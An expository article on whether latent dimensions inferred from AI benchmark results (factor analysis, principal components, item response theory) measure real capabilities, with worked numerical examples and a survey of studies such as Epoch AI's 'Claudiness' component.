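# Validity of latent-space representations for evaluating AI systems

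## Test batteries, latent variables and the meaning of validity

A latent-space representation of an AI system is a short list of numbers inferred from the system's results on many tests. The numbers are the system's coordinates in a space with a few dimensions. To find these dimensions, evaluators give a set of tests, called a *battery*, to many AI models and look for a few dimensions that account for most of the differences in the results. They usually give the dimensions names, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". The technique comes from psychology, where Spearman developed it in 1904 for intelligence tests. Psychologists still disagree about whether such dimensions are real properties of the people tested or only a compact way of describing their scores, and the same question now applies to AI models.

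### From a table of results to a point in a space

The input is a *response matrix*, a table with one row per model and one column per test or question. The small example below is invented, with results in per cent.

| Model | Maths problems solved | Coding tasks solved | Plain harmful requests refused | Disguised harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84 | 40 | 32 |
| B | 80 | 78 | 88 | 80 |
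| C | 61 | 55 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 49 | 47 | 52 | 38 |
| E | 30 | 26 | 80 | 70 |

The simplest summary replaces each row by its average. Models A and C then both average 61.5, although A is 29 points better at maths and refuses far fewer harmful requests. A much more accurate summary uses two numbers per row, the mean of the maths and coding results and the mean of the two refusal results, so that A becomes (87, 36) and C becomes (58, 65). Adding 2 points to the first number estimates the maths result, and subtracting 2 estimates the coding result; adding 5 points to the second estimates the refusal result for plain requests, and subtracting 5 estimates the result for disguised ones. All twenty estimates are within two points of the original results.

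Each of the two numbers estimates a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the pattern of results. These few variables define the *latent space*, in which each model is a point. The columns in the example fell into obvious pairs, but with hundreds of columns, researchers use factor analysis, an item response model or a trained *encoder* to group them. An encoder is a function or table that assigns each model its point.

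Bollen surveyed the social-science literature and found that most definitions of "latent variable" are tied to a particular statistical model. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes a condition common to many of them, called *local independence*. If a latent variable underlies several scores, then the scores are statistically independent among subjects with the same value of that variable. Among AI models with the same value of the latent variable, knowing which ones did well at maths should not help in guessing which did well at coding.

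Real response matrices are larger and messier. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, lists one of 48 models by 12,257 questions for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and one of 134 systems by 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Each row of the SWE-bench matrix is a model together with its scaffold, the software through which it searches and uses tools, so any number inferred from that row depends partly on the scaffold. Many matrices also have missing entries. The one for LiveCodeBench, a programming test that grows over time, is 88.8% full because evaluators ran the older models on earlier, smaller sets of problems. Newer models tend to be more capable, so the gaps are not random. A column may be a single question or a whole benchmark (a published test with its own questions and scoring rule), and *item* means either.

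The maths and coding columns concern *capability*, what a model can do when it tries, while the refusal columns concern *disposition* (some researchers call it propensity), what a model tends to do.

Evaluators have practical reasons to want such summaries. A common scale lets them compare models that have taken different tests, which raw scores do not allow. If a few numbers reproduce a thousand results, a well-chosen fraction of the questions may be enough to place a new model, which saves money. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes forecasting work that predicts scores on new tasks by feeding such numbers into scaling laws, which relate performance to a model's size and training. Auditors care more about the property being measured than about the test. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) notes that leaderboard rankings inform what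 organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. Few buyers want a high score on a maths benchmark for its own sake; as Kearns puts it, they want to know whether the system can do mathematics.

Kearns adds that, by the law of large numbers, many flawed tests of mathematical reasoning should together give a better estimate than any one of them. This holds for flaws that vary independently from test to test. But a flaw shared by the whole battery, such as a strict answer format that some models handle badly, stays in the estimate no matter how many tests the evaluator adds.

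### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and *validity* is how well it reflects the property it is meant to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. The blog post *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) argues that researchers often confuse the two.

A test can be reliable without being valid. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, mention a test called Interpretation of Data, which was supposed to measure reasoning. Its scores also depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the item was about. Such a habit can be as repeatable as a skill. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that high internal consistency, meaning close agreement among a test's items, may lower validity. Results on forty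 near-identical algebra questions will be highly consistent, but the questions cover very little of mathematical reasoning.

### Three views of what a latent variable is

Cronbach and Meehl introduced *construct validity* for cases in which no outside criterion is enough to validate a test. An employer who wants a test to predict job performance only needs to check that its scores correlate with job performance. Someone who claims that a test measures anxiety has no such criterion, because anxiety is a construct, an attribute that the theorist postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance.

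Cronbach and Meehl's worked example starts from a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety requires one, because X might measure academic ambition instead. The investigator therefore collects more data and finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. These results make it unlikely that X measures ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws used to predict such correlations a *nomological network*. It links constructs to one another and, at some points, to observable things. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and investigators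 can adopt a construct but never prove it correct.

The method can roughly estimate validity. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. If "creativity" means something independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that plausibly involves creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound for the relevant share. That share would then lie between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range.

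On the realist view, validity requires more than a web of correlations. In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validation research should therefore study how the attribute produces the responses. In a 2003 paper, they defend the requirement that the attribute exist. A latent variable model treats the scores as depending on the latent variable, but researchers estimate that variable by computing a weighted sum of the scores. Borsboom and colleagues argue that only a realist reading consistently connects this sum to the variable in the model.

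They acknowledge that a model can fit the data even when the variable it postulates does not exist, because any set of data is compatible with an indefinite number of explanations. A variable that describes differences *between* people also does not necessarily describe anything *within* one person. Suppose 70% of people at John's level of intelligence answer a question correctly. Each of them may have a 70% chance of success, or 70% of them may always succeed and the rest always fail. To tell these apart, psychologists would have to ask John the same question many times and wipe his memory each time. Weinberger has objected that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015).

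AI evaluators are better placed than psychologists to investigate these questions. They can ask the same model one question a thousand times with no memory carried over, which separates John's two cases. They can also retrain a copy of the model and compare it with the original, which gives evidence about whether the latent variable is a cause inside a single model.

On the instrumental view, a summary only has to be useful. Cronbach and Meehl allow for this view when they say that a researcher may treat factors as a working frame of reference and prefer whichever set supports the most inferences, whereas regarding them as "real dimensions" carries a substantial burden of proof. Some recent AI papers go further and define capability itself by observed performance. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance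 across groups of similar test conditions. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present when a model's expected score, averaged over a range of questions and prompts, is significantly above a baseline and robust to small changes in wording.

How much the choice matters depends on the use. A buyer comparing finished models may need only good predictions. If an auditor asks what a model would do after further training, a summary that was accurate for the old models may be inaccurate, because the test battery didn't include that change.

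### What it is for a model to have a capability

Defining capability by scores can misclassify models that succeed for the wrong reason or fail for an irrelevant one. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that handles both cases. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions (such as the prompt and sampling method) under which the model reliably succeeds across questions when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

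Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural check for "trying", a term used here without implying anything about intentions. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. For example, suppose a model asked for 23 + 34 answers 57. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question also answers the original question correctly, but it fails the check. Memorised answers raise the same problem on a larger scale. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its success on them was poor evidence of causal reasoning.

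Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards the outputs on which the model was not trying and judges reliability on the rest. This matters for response matrices because a zero in a column of questions about dangerous chemistry may come from ignorance or from refusal. The two call for opposite conclusions about capability, yet most matrices record them identically. Harding and Sharadin concede that the check has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, and behaviour alone cannot separate two capabilities that would always produce the same outputs. Settling such cases may require examining the model's internal computation.

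### How much evidence benchmarks come with

A latent space inherits the considerable weaknesses of the tests it is built from. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the benchmark articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

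The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. It is also approximate, because when two reviewers coded 46 articles separately, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neither point strengthens the case for the benchmarks. Bean and colleagues mention factor analysis as one way to extract capabilities with less interference from side skills such as following a format, but it can only remove interference that varies separately from the capability.

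### Five tests for a real dimension

An *artefact* is a feature of the latent space that comes from the method, the sample of models or the scoring rather than from the property of interest. Anyone who claims that a dimension is real needs evidence against several kinds of artefact.

The first test is *identifiability*, which requires that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one set of latent values, up to harmless changes such as a reversed sign or a different unit. The invented matrix fails this test. We can replace each model's two numbers with their sum and difference, so that A's (87, 36) becomes (123, 51). The old pair can be calculated from the new one, so the new pair reproduces the table just as well. The fit therefore gives no reason to prefer "skill" and "refusal" over "skill plus refusal" and "skill minus refusal".

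To check a method by *recovery of known values*, a researcher chooses latent values, generates artificial results from them under the method's own assumptions, and sees whether the method recovers those values. If it fails, it deserves little trust on real data. Success shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

A real dimension should also be *stable* when the analysis uses other models or items. Across the example's five models, the two summary numbers have a correlation of −0.26, but across B, C and D alone it is 0.98. An analyst who had tested only those three would have concluded that skill and refusal were one dimension.

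The next criterion is *prediction of unseen results*, meaning results from models or tests not used to build the space. Instrumentalists care about this criterion most, and its results can differ from those of the other criteria. Zhu analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of them stand-ins for paid work. Those four did not form a separate factor, but with the linear methods that fit best, three factors predicted held-out scores on them better than a single general index did.

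The last test is the *expected response when the model is changed*, and it comes closest to meeting the realist's demand for a cause. Cronbach and Meehl discuss its human counterpart, coaching. Coaching that raises pupils' test scores supports the test if it also improves their intellectual work in school. If their schoolwork stays the same, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Likewise, if a developer trains model A to refuse more harmful requests, its refusal value should rise on kinds of request absent from the training, while its maths and coding results stay roughly the same.

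## Factor analysis and principal components of benchmark scores

Factor analysis is the oldest way of turning a response matrix into a latent space. It looks for a few latent variables that would produce the correlations between tests. Published factor analyses of AI benchmarks report between one and eight dimensions, and much of the difference comes from the analysts' choices.

### The common-factor model

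The model splits each score into a shared part and a unique part:

x = Λf + e

Here x lists one AI model's scores on p tests, with each test rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across models. The vector f lists the model's values on k latent variables, the *common factors*, where k is much smaller than p. Λ is a table of loadings with one row per test and one column per factor. The last term, e, is the unique part, which covers everything that affects only one test, including noise. By assumption, the unique parts are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another, a weaker, linear form of local independence.

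These assumptions imply a covariance matrix for the scores:

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + E

Φ holds the correlations among the factors. E has the unique variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the factors must account for every correlation between two different tests. To fit the model, the analyst searches for loadings and unique variances that bring Σ as close as possible to the observed correlations.

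Suppose one factor underlies three tests, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. A test's *communality*, the share of its variance that comes from the factor, is its loading squared, so the communalities are 81%, 64% and 36%. The rest of each test's variance is unique.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) fit the model by *principal axis factoring*. This procedure replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with estimated communalities, extracts factors, recalculates the communalities and repeats until the communalities converge. They also assume that the factors are uncorrelated, so Φ drops out of the formula. With more than one factor, the analyst can still rotate the loadings without changing the fit.

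To place a new AI model in the space, Maimon and colleagues multiply its standardised scores by ΛᵀR⁻¹, where R is the correlation matrix. In the three-test example, this gives weights of 0.62, 0.29 and 0.12, so the test with the highest loading counts about five times as much as the one with the lowest. The weights stay fixed once the analyst has fitted the factor model, so factor analysis already supplies a linear encoder. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, likewise describes the common-factor model as a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them.

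### How principal components differ

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the tests that has the largest variance, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It doesn't separate out a unique part for each test, so it uses all of a test's variance, including noise and anything specific to that test.

For the three tests above, PCA gives first-component loadings of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.77, whereas the true factor loadings were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The weakest test's loading rises most because the component is partly made up of that test, including its unique variance. The component also accounts for 72% of the total variance, while the common factor accounts for only 60%. Percentages of variance from PCA studies are therefore not comparable with those from factor analyses. The gap between the two methods narrows when a battery has many tests that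 share most of their variance.

Maimon and colleagues chose factor analysis over principal component analysis (PCA) because a single high-variance, idiosyncratic test can dominate a principal component. Kearns similarly criticizes forecasting work that uses components as capability estimates. Because PCA does not account for measurement error, the estimates overfit the benchmarks used to compute them. This matters less when the goal is only a compact description of the scores.

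### Deciding how many factors to keep

Neither method determines the number of dimensions. Analysts usually choose it by looking at the *eigenvalues* of the correlation matrix, which are the variances of the successive components. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of a 44-test battery add up to 44 and average 1.

Under *Kaiser's rule*, the analyst keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should account for more variance than a single test does. A *scree plot* shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst looks for the bend where the steep part gives way to a flat tail. People can disagree about where the bend is. The analyst can also add components until together they account for a set share of the variance.

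*Parallel analysis* compares the eigenvalues with those of random data. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a common version, in which the analyst simulates 500 data sets of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one and calculates their eigenvalues. The analyst then compares each real eigenvalue, from largest to smallest, with the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues of the same rank, and stops at the first that does not exceed it.

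The comparison is useful because small samples produce large eigenvalues by chance. Maimon and colleagues had scores for 60 AI models on 44 tests. A table of pure noise that size would have about 18 eigenvalues above 1, the largest a little above 3, so Kaiser's rule is a very weak filter here. Maimon and colleagues combined it with a threshold of 85% of the variance and arrived at eight factors. They describe this number as a balance between statistical support, robustness and interpretability, and do not claim it is the only correct one.

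*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) shows how the choice of method can change the number of factors retained from the same data. It analyses estimates of 134 AI models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks. Parallel analysis gives three factors when the random eigenvalues come from the same extraction method as the factors, and two when they come from PCA. One factor explains 47% of the variance, two explain 69% and three explain 77%, so a threshold of 85% would require at least four. The paper retains three, partly because the three-factor model also passes a conventional test of fit that the two-factor model fails. Two of the three factors are weakly supported because each rests mainly on two benchmarks.

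Parallel analysis can also give far too many factors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies it to a questionnaire on which language models rate themselves. The data had 240 questions and 375 rows (15 runs from each of 25 models). Parallel analysis gave 19 factors, which the researchers attributed to many weak loadings. They compared solutions with five to nine factors and kept five, which explain 31.2% of the variance.

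A simpler explanation for the 19 factors may be that parallel analysis treats the rows as independent, although runs of the same model resemble each other. If all 15 runs of each model were identical, the table would have only 25 distinct rows. Even if the answers were random, their total variance of 240 would then fall on at most 24 components, with an average eigenvalue of 10. Random data with 375 independent rows have a largest eigenvalue of only about 3.2, so parallel analysis could return two dozen factors from noise. Real runs differ somewhat, which weakens the effect, but anyone who adds repeated runs to enlarge a sample should also include the repeats in the simulated data.

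### How factors get their names

Factor analysis gives each factor a column of loadings but no label. To name a factor, an analyst usually lists the tests with the highest loadings and looks for something they have in common. Maimon and colleagues found that the reading test SQuALity and a maths test load on the same factor, which they named "precision & fidelity", reasoning that both tests reward exactness. This is plausible, but the loadings do not rule out another explanation, such as the two tests being scored in similar ways.

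*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits a three-factor model for right-or-wrong answers to the results of 5,055 AI models on 858 questions from six benchmarks. One factor draws mainly on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the paper calls it "misconception resistance". That name goes beyond the evidence, because TruthfulQA's questions also share a format, an author team and a scoring rule, which could also explain the factor. To separate the effect of misconceptions from the rest, the set of benchmarks would need a second test of misconceptions with a different format.

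Some researchers now use language models to name factors. Maimon and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 propose labels from short descriptions of the leading tests, partly to reduce individual bias, and report that the labels were consistent across models and prompts. *FactorFlow* (2026), a tool for interpreting factor analyses, uses a prompt that requires a label of one to four words, a description and a justification for every factor. The prompt does not allow the language model to omit any of these, so even a factor made of noise will get a name and a justification. Agreement between two language models is also weak evidence that a label is correct, since both are given the same list of tests and have learned the same associations.

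### Findings from AI benchmarks

Benchmarks with very different content rank AI models in much the same order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database. Benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, agree almost as well as those from the same category. In its summary, Epoch AI gives medians of 0.68 across categories and 0.79 within them, based on 17 benchmarks. Its description of the analysis reverses the two medians and gives the number of benchmarks as 15. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five AI models in common, so individual correlations are rough. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases tend to correlate highly, because models released far apart in time rank in the same order on almost any test.

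Correlations this high make a large first factor almost inevitable. Researchers have disagreed about what other factors exist. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A year later, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a dominant general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Kearns argues that the factors found in such studies are largely proxies for model size.

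Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor across 156 AI models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without searching the same box needlessly. GPT-5's score on this task rose from 0.631 with images alone to 0.989 with an added text description of the same boxes. They conclude that their tests correlate with general capability but also measure something distinct. Ten models are too few to show how distinct it is, but a general factor among ten benchmarks is still little evidence about skills that none of the ten requires.

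Maimon and colleagues' eight factors came from a wider set of tests that included summarisation, dialogue, and legal and medical questions. The factors include "general NLU" (natural language understanding), "long-document comprehension", "social & ethical judgment" and "grad-level reasoning". Surprisingly, two question-answering tests, GPQA and TriviaQA, fall on different factors, while a news paraphrase test and a legal contract test share one.

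The results in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* are close to a one-factor structure. Epoch AI ran a PCA on the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score, but included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight results. The first component explained about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of the maths benchmark FrontierMath to 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond.

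The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the remaining ones looked like noise. The second component had positive weights on tests of computer use and other multi-step tasks, and negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's analyst could make little sense of the pattern until a colleague recognized it as Claude. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Unlike the names discussed above, this one came from the models at each end, and it describes a developer's priorities more than a capability.

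Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores before running the PCA. It estimated each one from the scores of the five most similar models, giving closer models more weight. Models from the same developer may well be each other's nearest neighbours, in which case the filled-in scores would make them look more alike than they are. This is another reason to treat a borderline component with caution.

The studies disagree less than their factor counts suggest. The counts of one and eight differ partly because the methods measure different things. Parallel analysis identifies the dimensions that stand out from noise, while a variance threshold gives the number needed to reconstruct most of the table. Epoch AI's first component leaves about half the variance unexplained, so if Epoch AI had required 85% to be explained, as Maimon and colleagues did, it would have kept several components that it treated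 as noise. Other differences remain because the studies used different models and tests.

### A general factor without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, pointed out in 1916 that a general factor does not require a general ability. He later supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a random selection of them. In this model, two tests correlate because their selections overlap.

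Suppose there are 1,000 independent bonds of equal importance, and a test score is the sum of the bonds that the test uses. Test 1 uses 810 of them, test 2 uses 640 and test 3 uses 360. Tests 2 and 3 have about 230 bonds in common, so their correlation is 230 divided by the square root of 640 × 360, which is 0.48. Tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.72, and tests 1 and 3 at 0.54. These are the same correlations as in the earlier example, where a single factor had loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so no analysis of the correlations can tell the two cases apart.

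Someone who believes in the general factor can reply that it still measures something. In Thomson's model, a test's loading equals its correlation with the sum of all 1,000 bonds, so the factor estimates a subject's total across the bonds. For prediction, that is as good as a general ability. They can also argue that the overlap between tests is large. If all tests used the same number of bonds, a correlation of 0.68 between maths and coding benchmarks would require each test to use 68% of the bonds. A set of bonds that nearly every test uses so heavily starts to look a lot like a general ability.

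I find this reply stronger for people than for AI models, because AI models are products.

Models' abilities can rise together even when the tests don't overlap, because developers work on many abilities at once. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do many things.

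Epoch AI takes Claudiness as only weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding (multi-step programming tasks), and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether it correlates with the general component, but outsiders cannot confirm that a benchmark qualifies because they do not know what was in the training data. A developer could run a more direct test by training a model on one skill and measuring the others. Large gains on unrelated tests would favour the deep reading.

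### Difficulty factors

A second dimension can be as misleading as a general one. In this example, five AI models differ in a single ability θ, with values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and three tests have difficulties b of −2, 0 and 2. Every score follows the S-shaped curve σ(2(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), without noise.

| Ability | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
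| −1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

All three tests rank the models in the same order, but the medium test correlates only 0.77 with each of the others, and the easy and hard tests correlate 0.44 with each other. The easy test mostly separates the weakest model from the rest, and the hard test mostly separates the strongest. The correlations are below 1 because correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and these scores follow a curve.

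PCA represents the curve as an extra dimension. The first component explains 78% of the variance and the second explains 19%. The second component has weights of 0.71 on the easy test, 0 on the medium test and −0.71 on the hard test, so an analyst could easily name it "basic versus advanced skills". However, the five models' values on this component are −0.90, 0.50, 0.81, 0.50 and −0.90, which gives the weakest and strongest models the same value. Plotting the second component against the first produces an arch, which is a useful warning sign of this problem in real data.

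Factor analysis has the same problem. One factor could reproduce the three correlations only if the medium test had a loading of 1.16, and therefore a communality of 134%, which is impossible.

Even here, the number of dimensions depends on the retention rule. The second eigenvalue is 0.56, so Kaiser's rule gives one dimension, while a threshold of 85% of the variance gives two. Adding tests makes the false second dimension harder to reject. With two tests at each difficulty, the second eigenvalue doubles to 1.12, which is above Kaiser's cutoff of 1. With ten tests at each difficulty and 100 models spread evenly over the five ability levels, it reaches 5.6, while the largest eigenvalue in random data of that size is about 2.3. Parallel analysis would therefore keep the false dimension, because it only removes dimensions that noise could explain, and these scores contain no noise.

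Psychologists have known about such *difficulty factors* since 1941, when Ferguson showed that tests of a single ability can yield several factors if they differ in difficulty. In 1965, McDonald traced the problem to fitting straight lines to curved relationships. The problem is especially severe for single questions. If 90% of models pass one question and 10% pass another, the correlation between the two cannot exceed 0.11, even if every model that passes the hard question also passes the easy one.

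Claudiness resembles a difficulty factor in one way, which is that GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini are at the same end of it. But difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would not easily put five models from one company at one end and five from another company at the opposite end.

Simulated data with only one ability and realistic difficulties provides a better check than random noise. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) uses this check on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. One of its measures of dimensionality is above zero even when a single factor drives every answer. The paper therefore compares the real value with values from simulated data sets of the same size, 29 models by 428 questions, in which the chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve.

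Analysts can also straighten the curve by taking the logit of each score before they calculate correlations. The logit of a score p is log(p/(1 − p)), which equals 2(θ − b) in the example, so all three tests then correlate perfectly and the second component disappears. A trained encoder with an S-shaped output could likewise rebuild all fifteen scores from one number per model, so the number of dimensions depends partly on which curves the analyst allows. The logit works for benchmark averages strictly between 0 and 1, but it is infinite for a single question, which a model either passes or fails. Pass/fail data therefore need a statistical model that includes the curve.

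## Item response models of single questions

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for answers to single questions. The models relate the chance of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty through an S-shaped curve, so a mix of easy and hard questions no longer creates a false second dimension. Large school assessments such as PISA use them. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that they amount to factor analysis for right-or-wrong data.

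### From a threshold to a curve

Suppose that an AI model's attempt at a question has an unobserved quality, which follows a straight line plus noise, as in factor analysis:

quality = a(θ − b) + noise

Here θ is the model's *ability*, b is the question's *difficulty* and a is its *discrimination*. The response matrix records only a pass if the quality is above zero and a fail otherwise. The model therefore passes whenever the noise exceeds −a(θ − b). If the noise follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the probability of a pass is

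P = σ(a(θ − b)) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the *two-parameter logistic model*. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half and the curve has a slope of a/4. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% if a = 2. Normally distributed noise would give almost the same curve.

The *one-parameter* or *Rasch model* sets a = 1 for every question. The odds of a pass are then e^(θ − b), so the ratio of two AI models' odds is the same on every question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, derives the same formula by assuming that the chance of a pass depends only on θ − b, through some rising curve, and that the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability. The curve must then be logistic. Anyone who treats the percentage of correct answers as a complete summary of ability therefore assumes the Rasch model,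 usually without checking whether it fits.

Multiple-choice questions need one more parameter because a weak model can guess the right answer. The three-parameter model is P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)), where c is the chance of guessing correctly, about 0.25 with four options.

### The same score with different abilities

Take four questions with the same difficulty, b = 0.

| Question | Discrimination | Model A | Model B |
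|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | pass | fail |
| 2 | 2 | pass | fail |
| 3 | 1 | fail | pass |
| 4 | 1 | fail | pass |

Both models score 2 out of 4. To estimate their abilities, the analyst looks for the θ that makes each model's answers most probable. With y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a fail, the logarithm of that probability is

Σ ya(θ − b) − Σ log(1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

The answers affect the estimate only through Σ ya, the summed discriminations of the questions that the model passed. This weighted score is 4 for A and 2 for B. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ ya = Σ aP, so the best estimate is the ability at which the expected weighted score equals the actual one. For model A,

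4 = 4σ(2θ) + 2σ(θ)

With x = e^θ, this becomes x³ = x + 2. The solution is x ≈ 1.52, so A's ability is about 0.42. By symmetry, B's is about −0.42. The Rasch model would give both an ability of 0.

Four questions are far too few to support this distinction, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.68. With a hundred questions in the same pattern, the error would fall to 0.14 and the gap would be clear.

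The weighted score does not include question difficulty. If all questions discriminate equally, an AI system that answers only the hard half of a test correctly gets the same ability estimate as one that answers only the easy half correctly. Passing only the hard half is so improbable under the logistic model that an analyst should suspect memorised answers or a scoring error.

A question with high discrimination separates models that do well on the rest of the battery from those that do badly, but this does not make the question relevant. If much of the battery rewards a strict answer format, the questions that depend most on the format may get the largest weights.

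### Several abilities at once

The multidimensional model replaces the single ability with a weighted sum:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Kθ_K + d)

K is the number of abilities, and d measures how easy the question is. With one ability, d equals −ab.

Adding abilities together lets a strong one make up for a weak one. On a question with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = −2, a model with abilities (2, 0) and a model with abilities (1, 1) both have a 50% chance. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this *compensatory* form with a non-compensatory one, in which a low ability limits the model's chance however high the other is. A simple version multiplies two curves, P = σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), which gives the first model a 44% chance and the second 53%. The product seems more realistic for a question that requires both reading a contract and doing a calculation, because excellent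 arithmetic won't help a model that misread the contract. Analysts still mostly use the sum, which is easier to fit.

As in factor analysis, the analyst can rotate the abilities without changing the fit. Test designers can often prevent this by using a *Q-matrix*, a table of which questions measure which abilities, and setting all other discriminations to zero.

### Assumptions and what they buy

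The curves must be *monotonic*, meaning that more ability never lowers the chance of a pass. If all the questions also depend on a single ability, each one should correlate positively with the total score on the others. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a search of nine benchmarks for questions that violate this pattern. Human experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, with faults such as wrong answer keys and graders that rejected "$7.00" when the key was "7". A valid question that tests a separate skill can also have a low correlation, so someone has to read the question before deleting it.

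Local independence lets the analyst multiply the probabilities of single answers, as in the worked example. Questions about the same passage can violate this assumption, since a model that misreads the passage may answer them all wrong.

The analyst also chooses the number of abilities before fitting the item response model. If some questions require a skill that the model leaves out, their answers will stay correlated after the analyst accounts for the included abilities. Questions about a shared passage show the same pattern, so the analyst cannot tell from the correlations alone whether to add another ability.

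Predictions from item response models always lie between 0 and 1, whereas the straight line of linear factor analysis can predict that a strong AI model will pass 110% of easy questions. Item response models also give difficulty its own parameter, so it no longer appears as a separate dimension.

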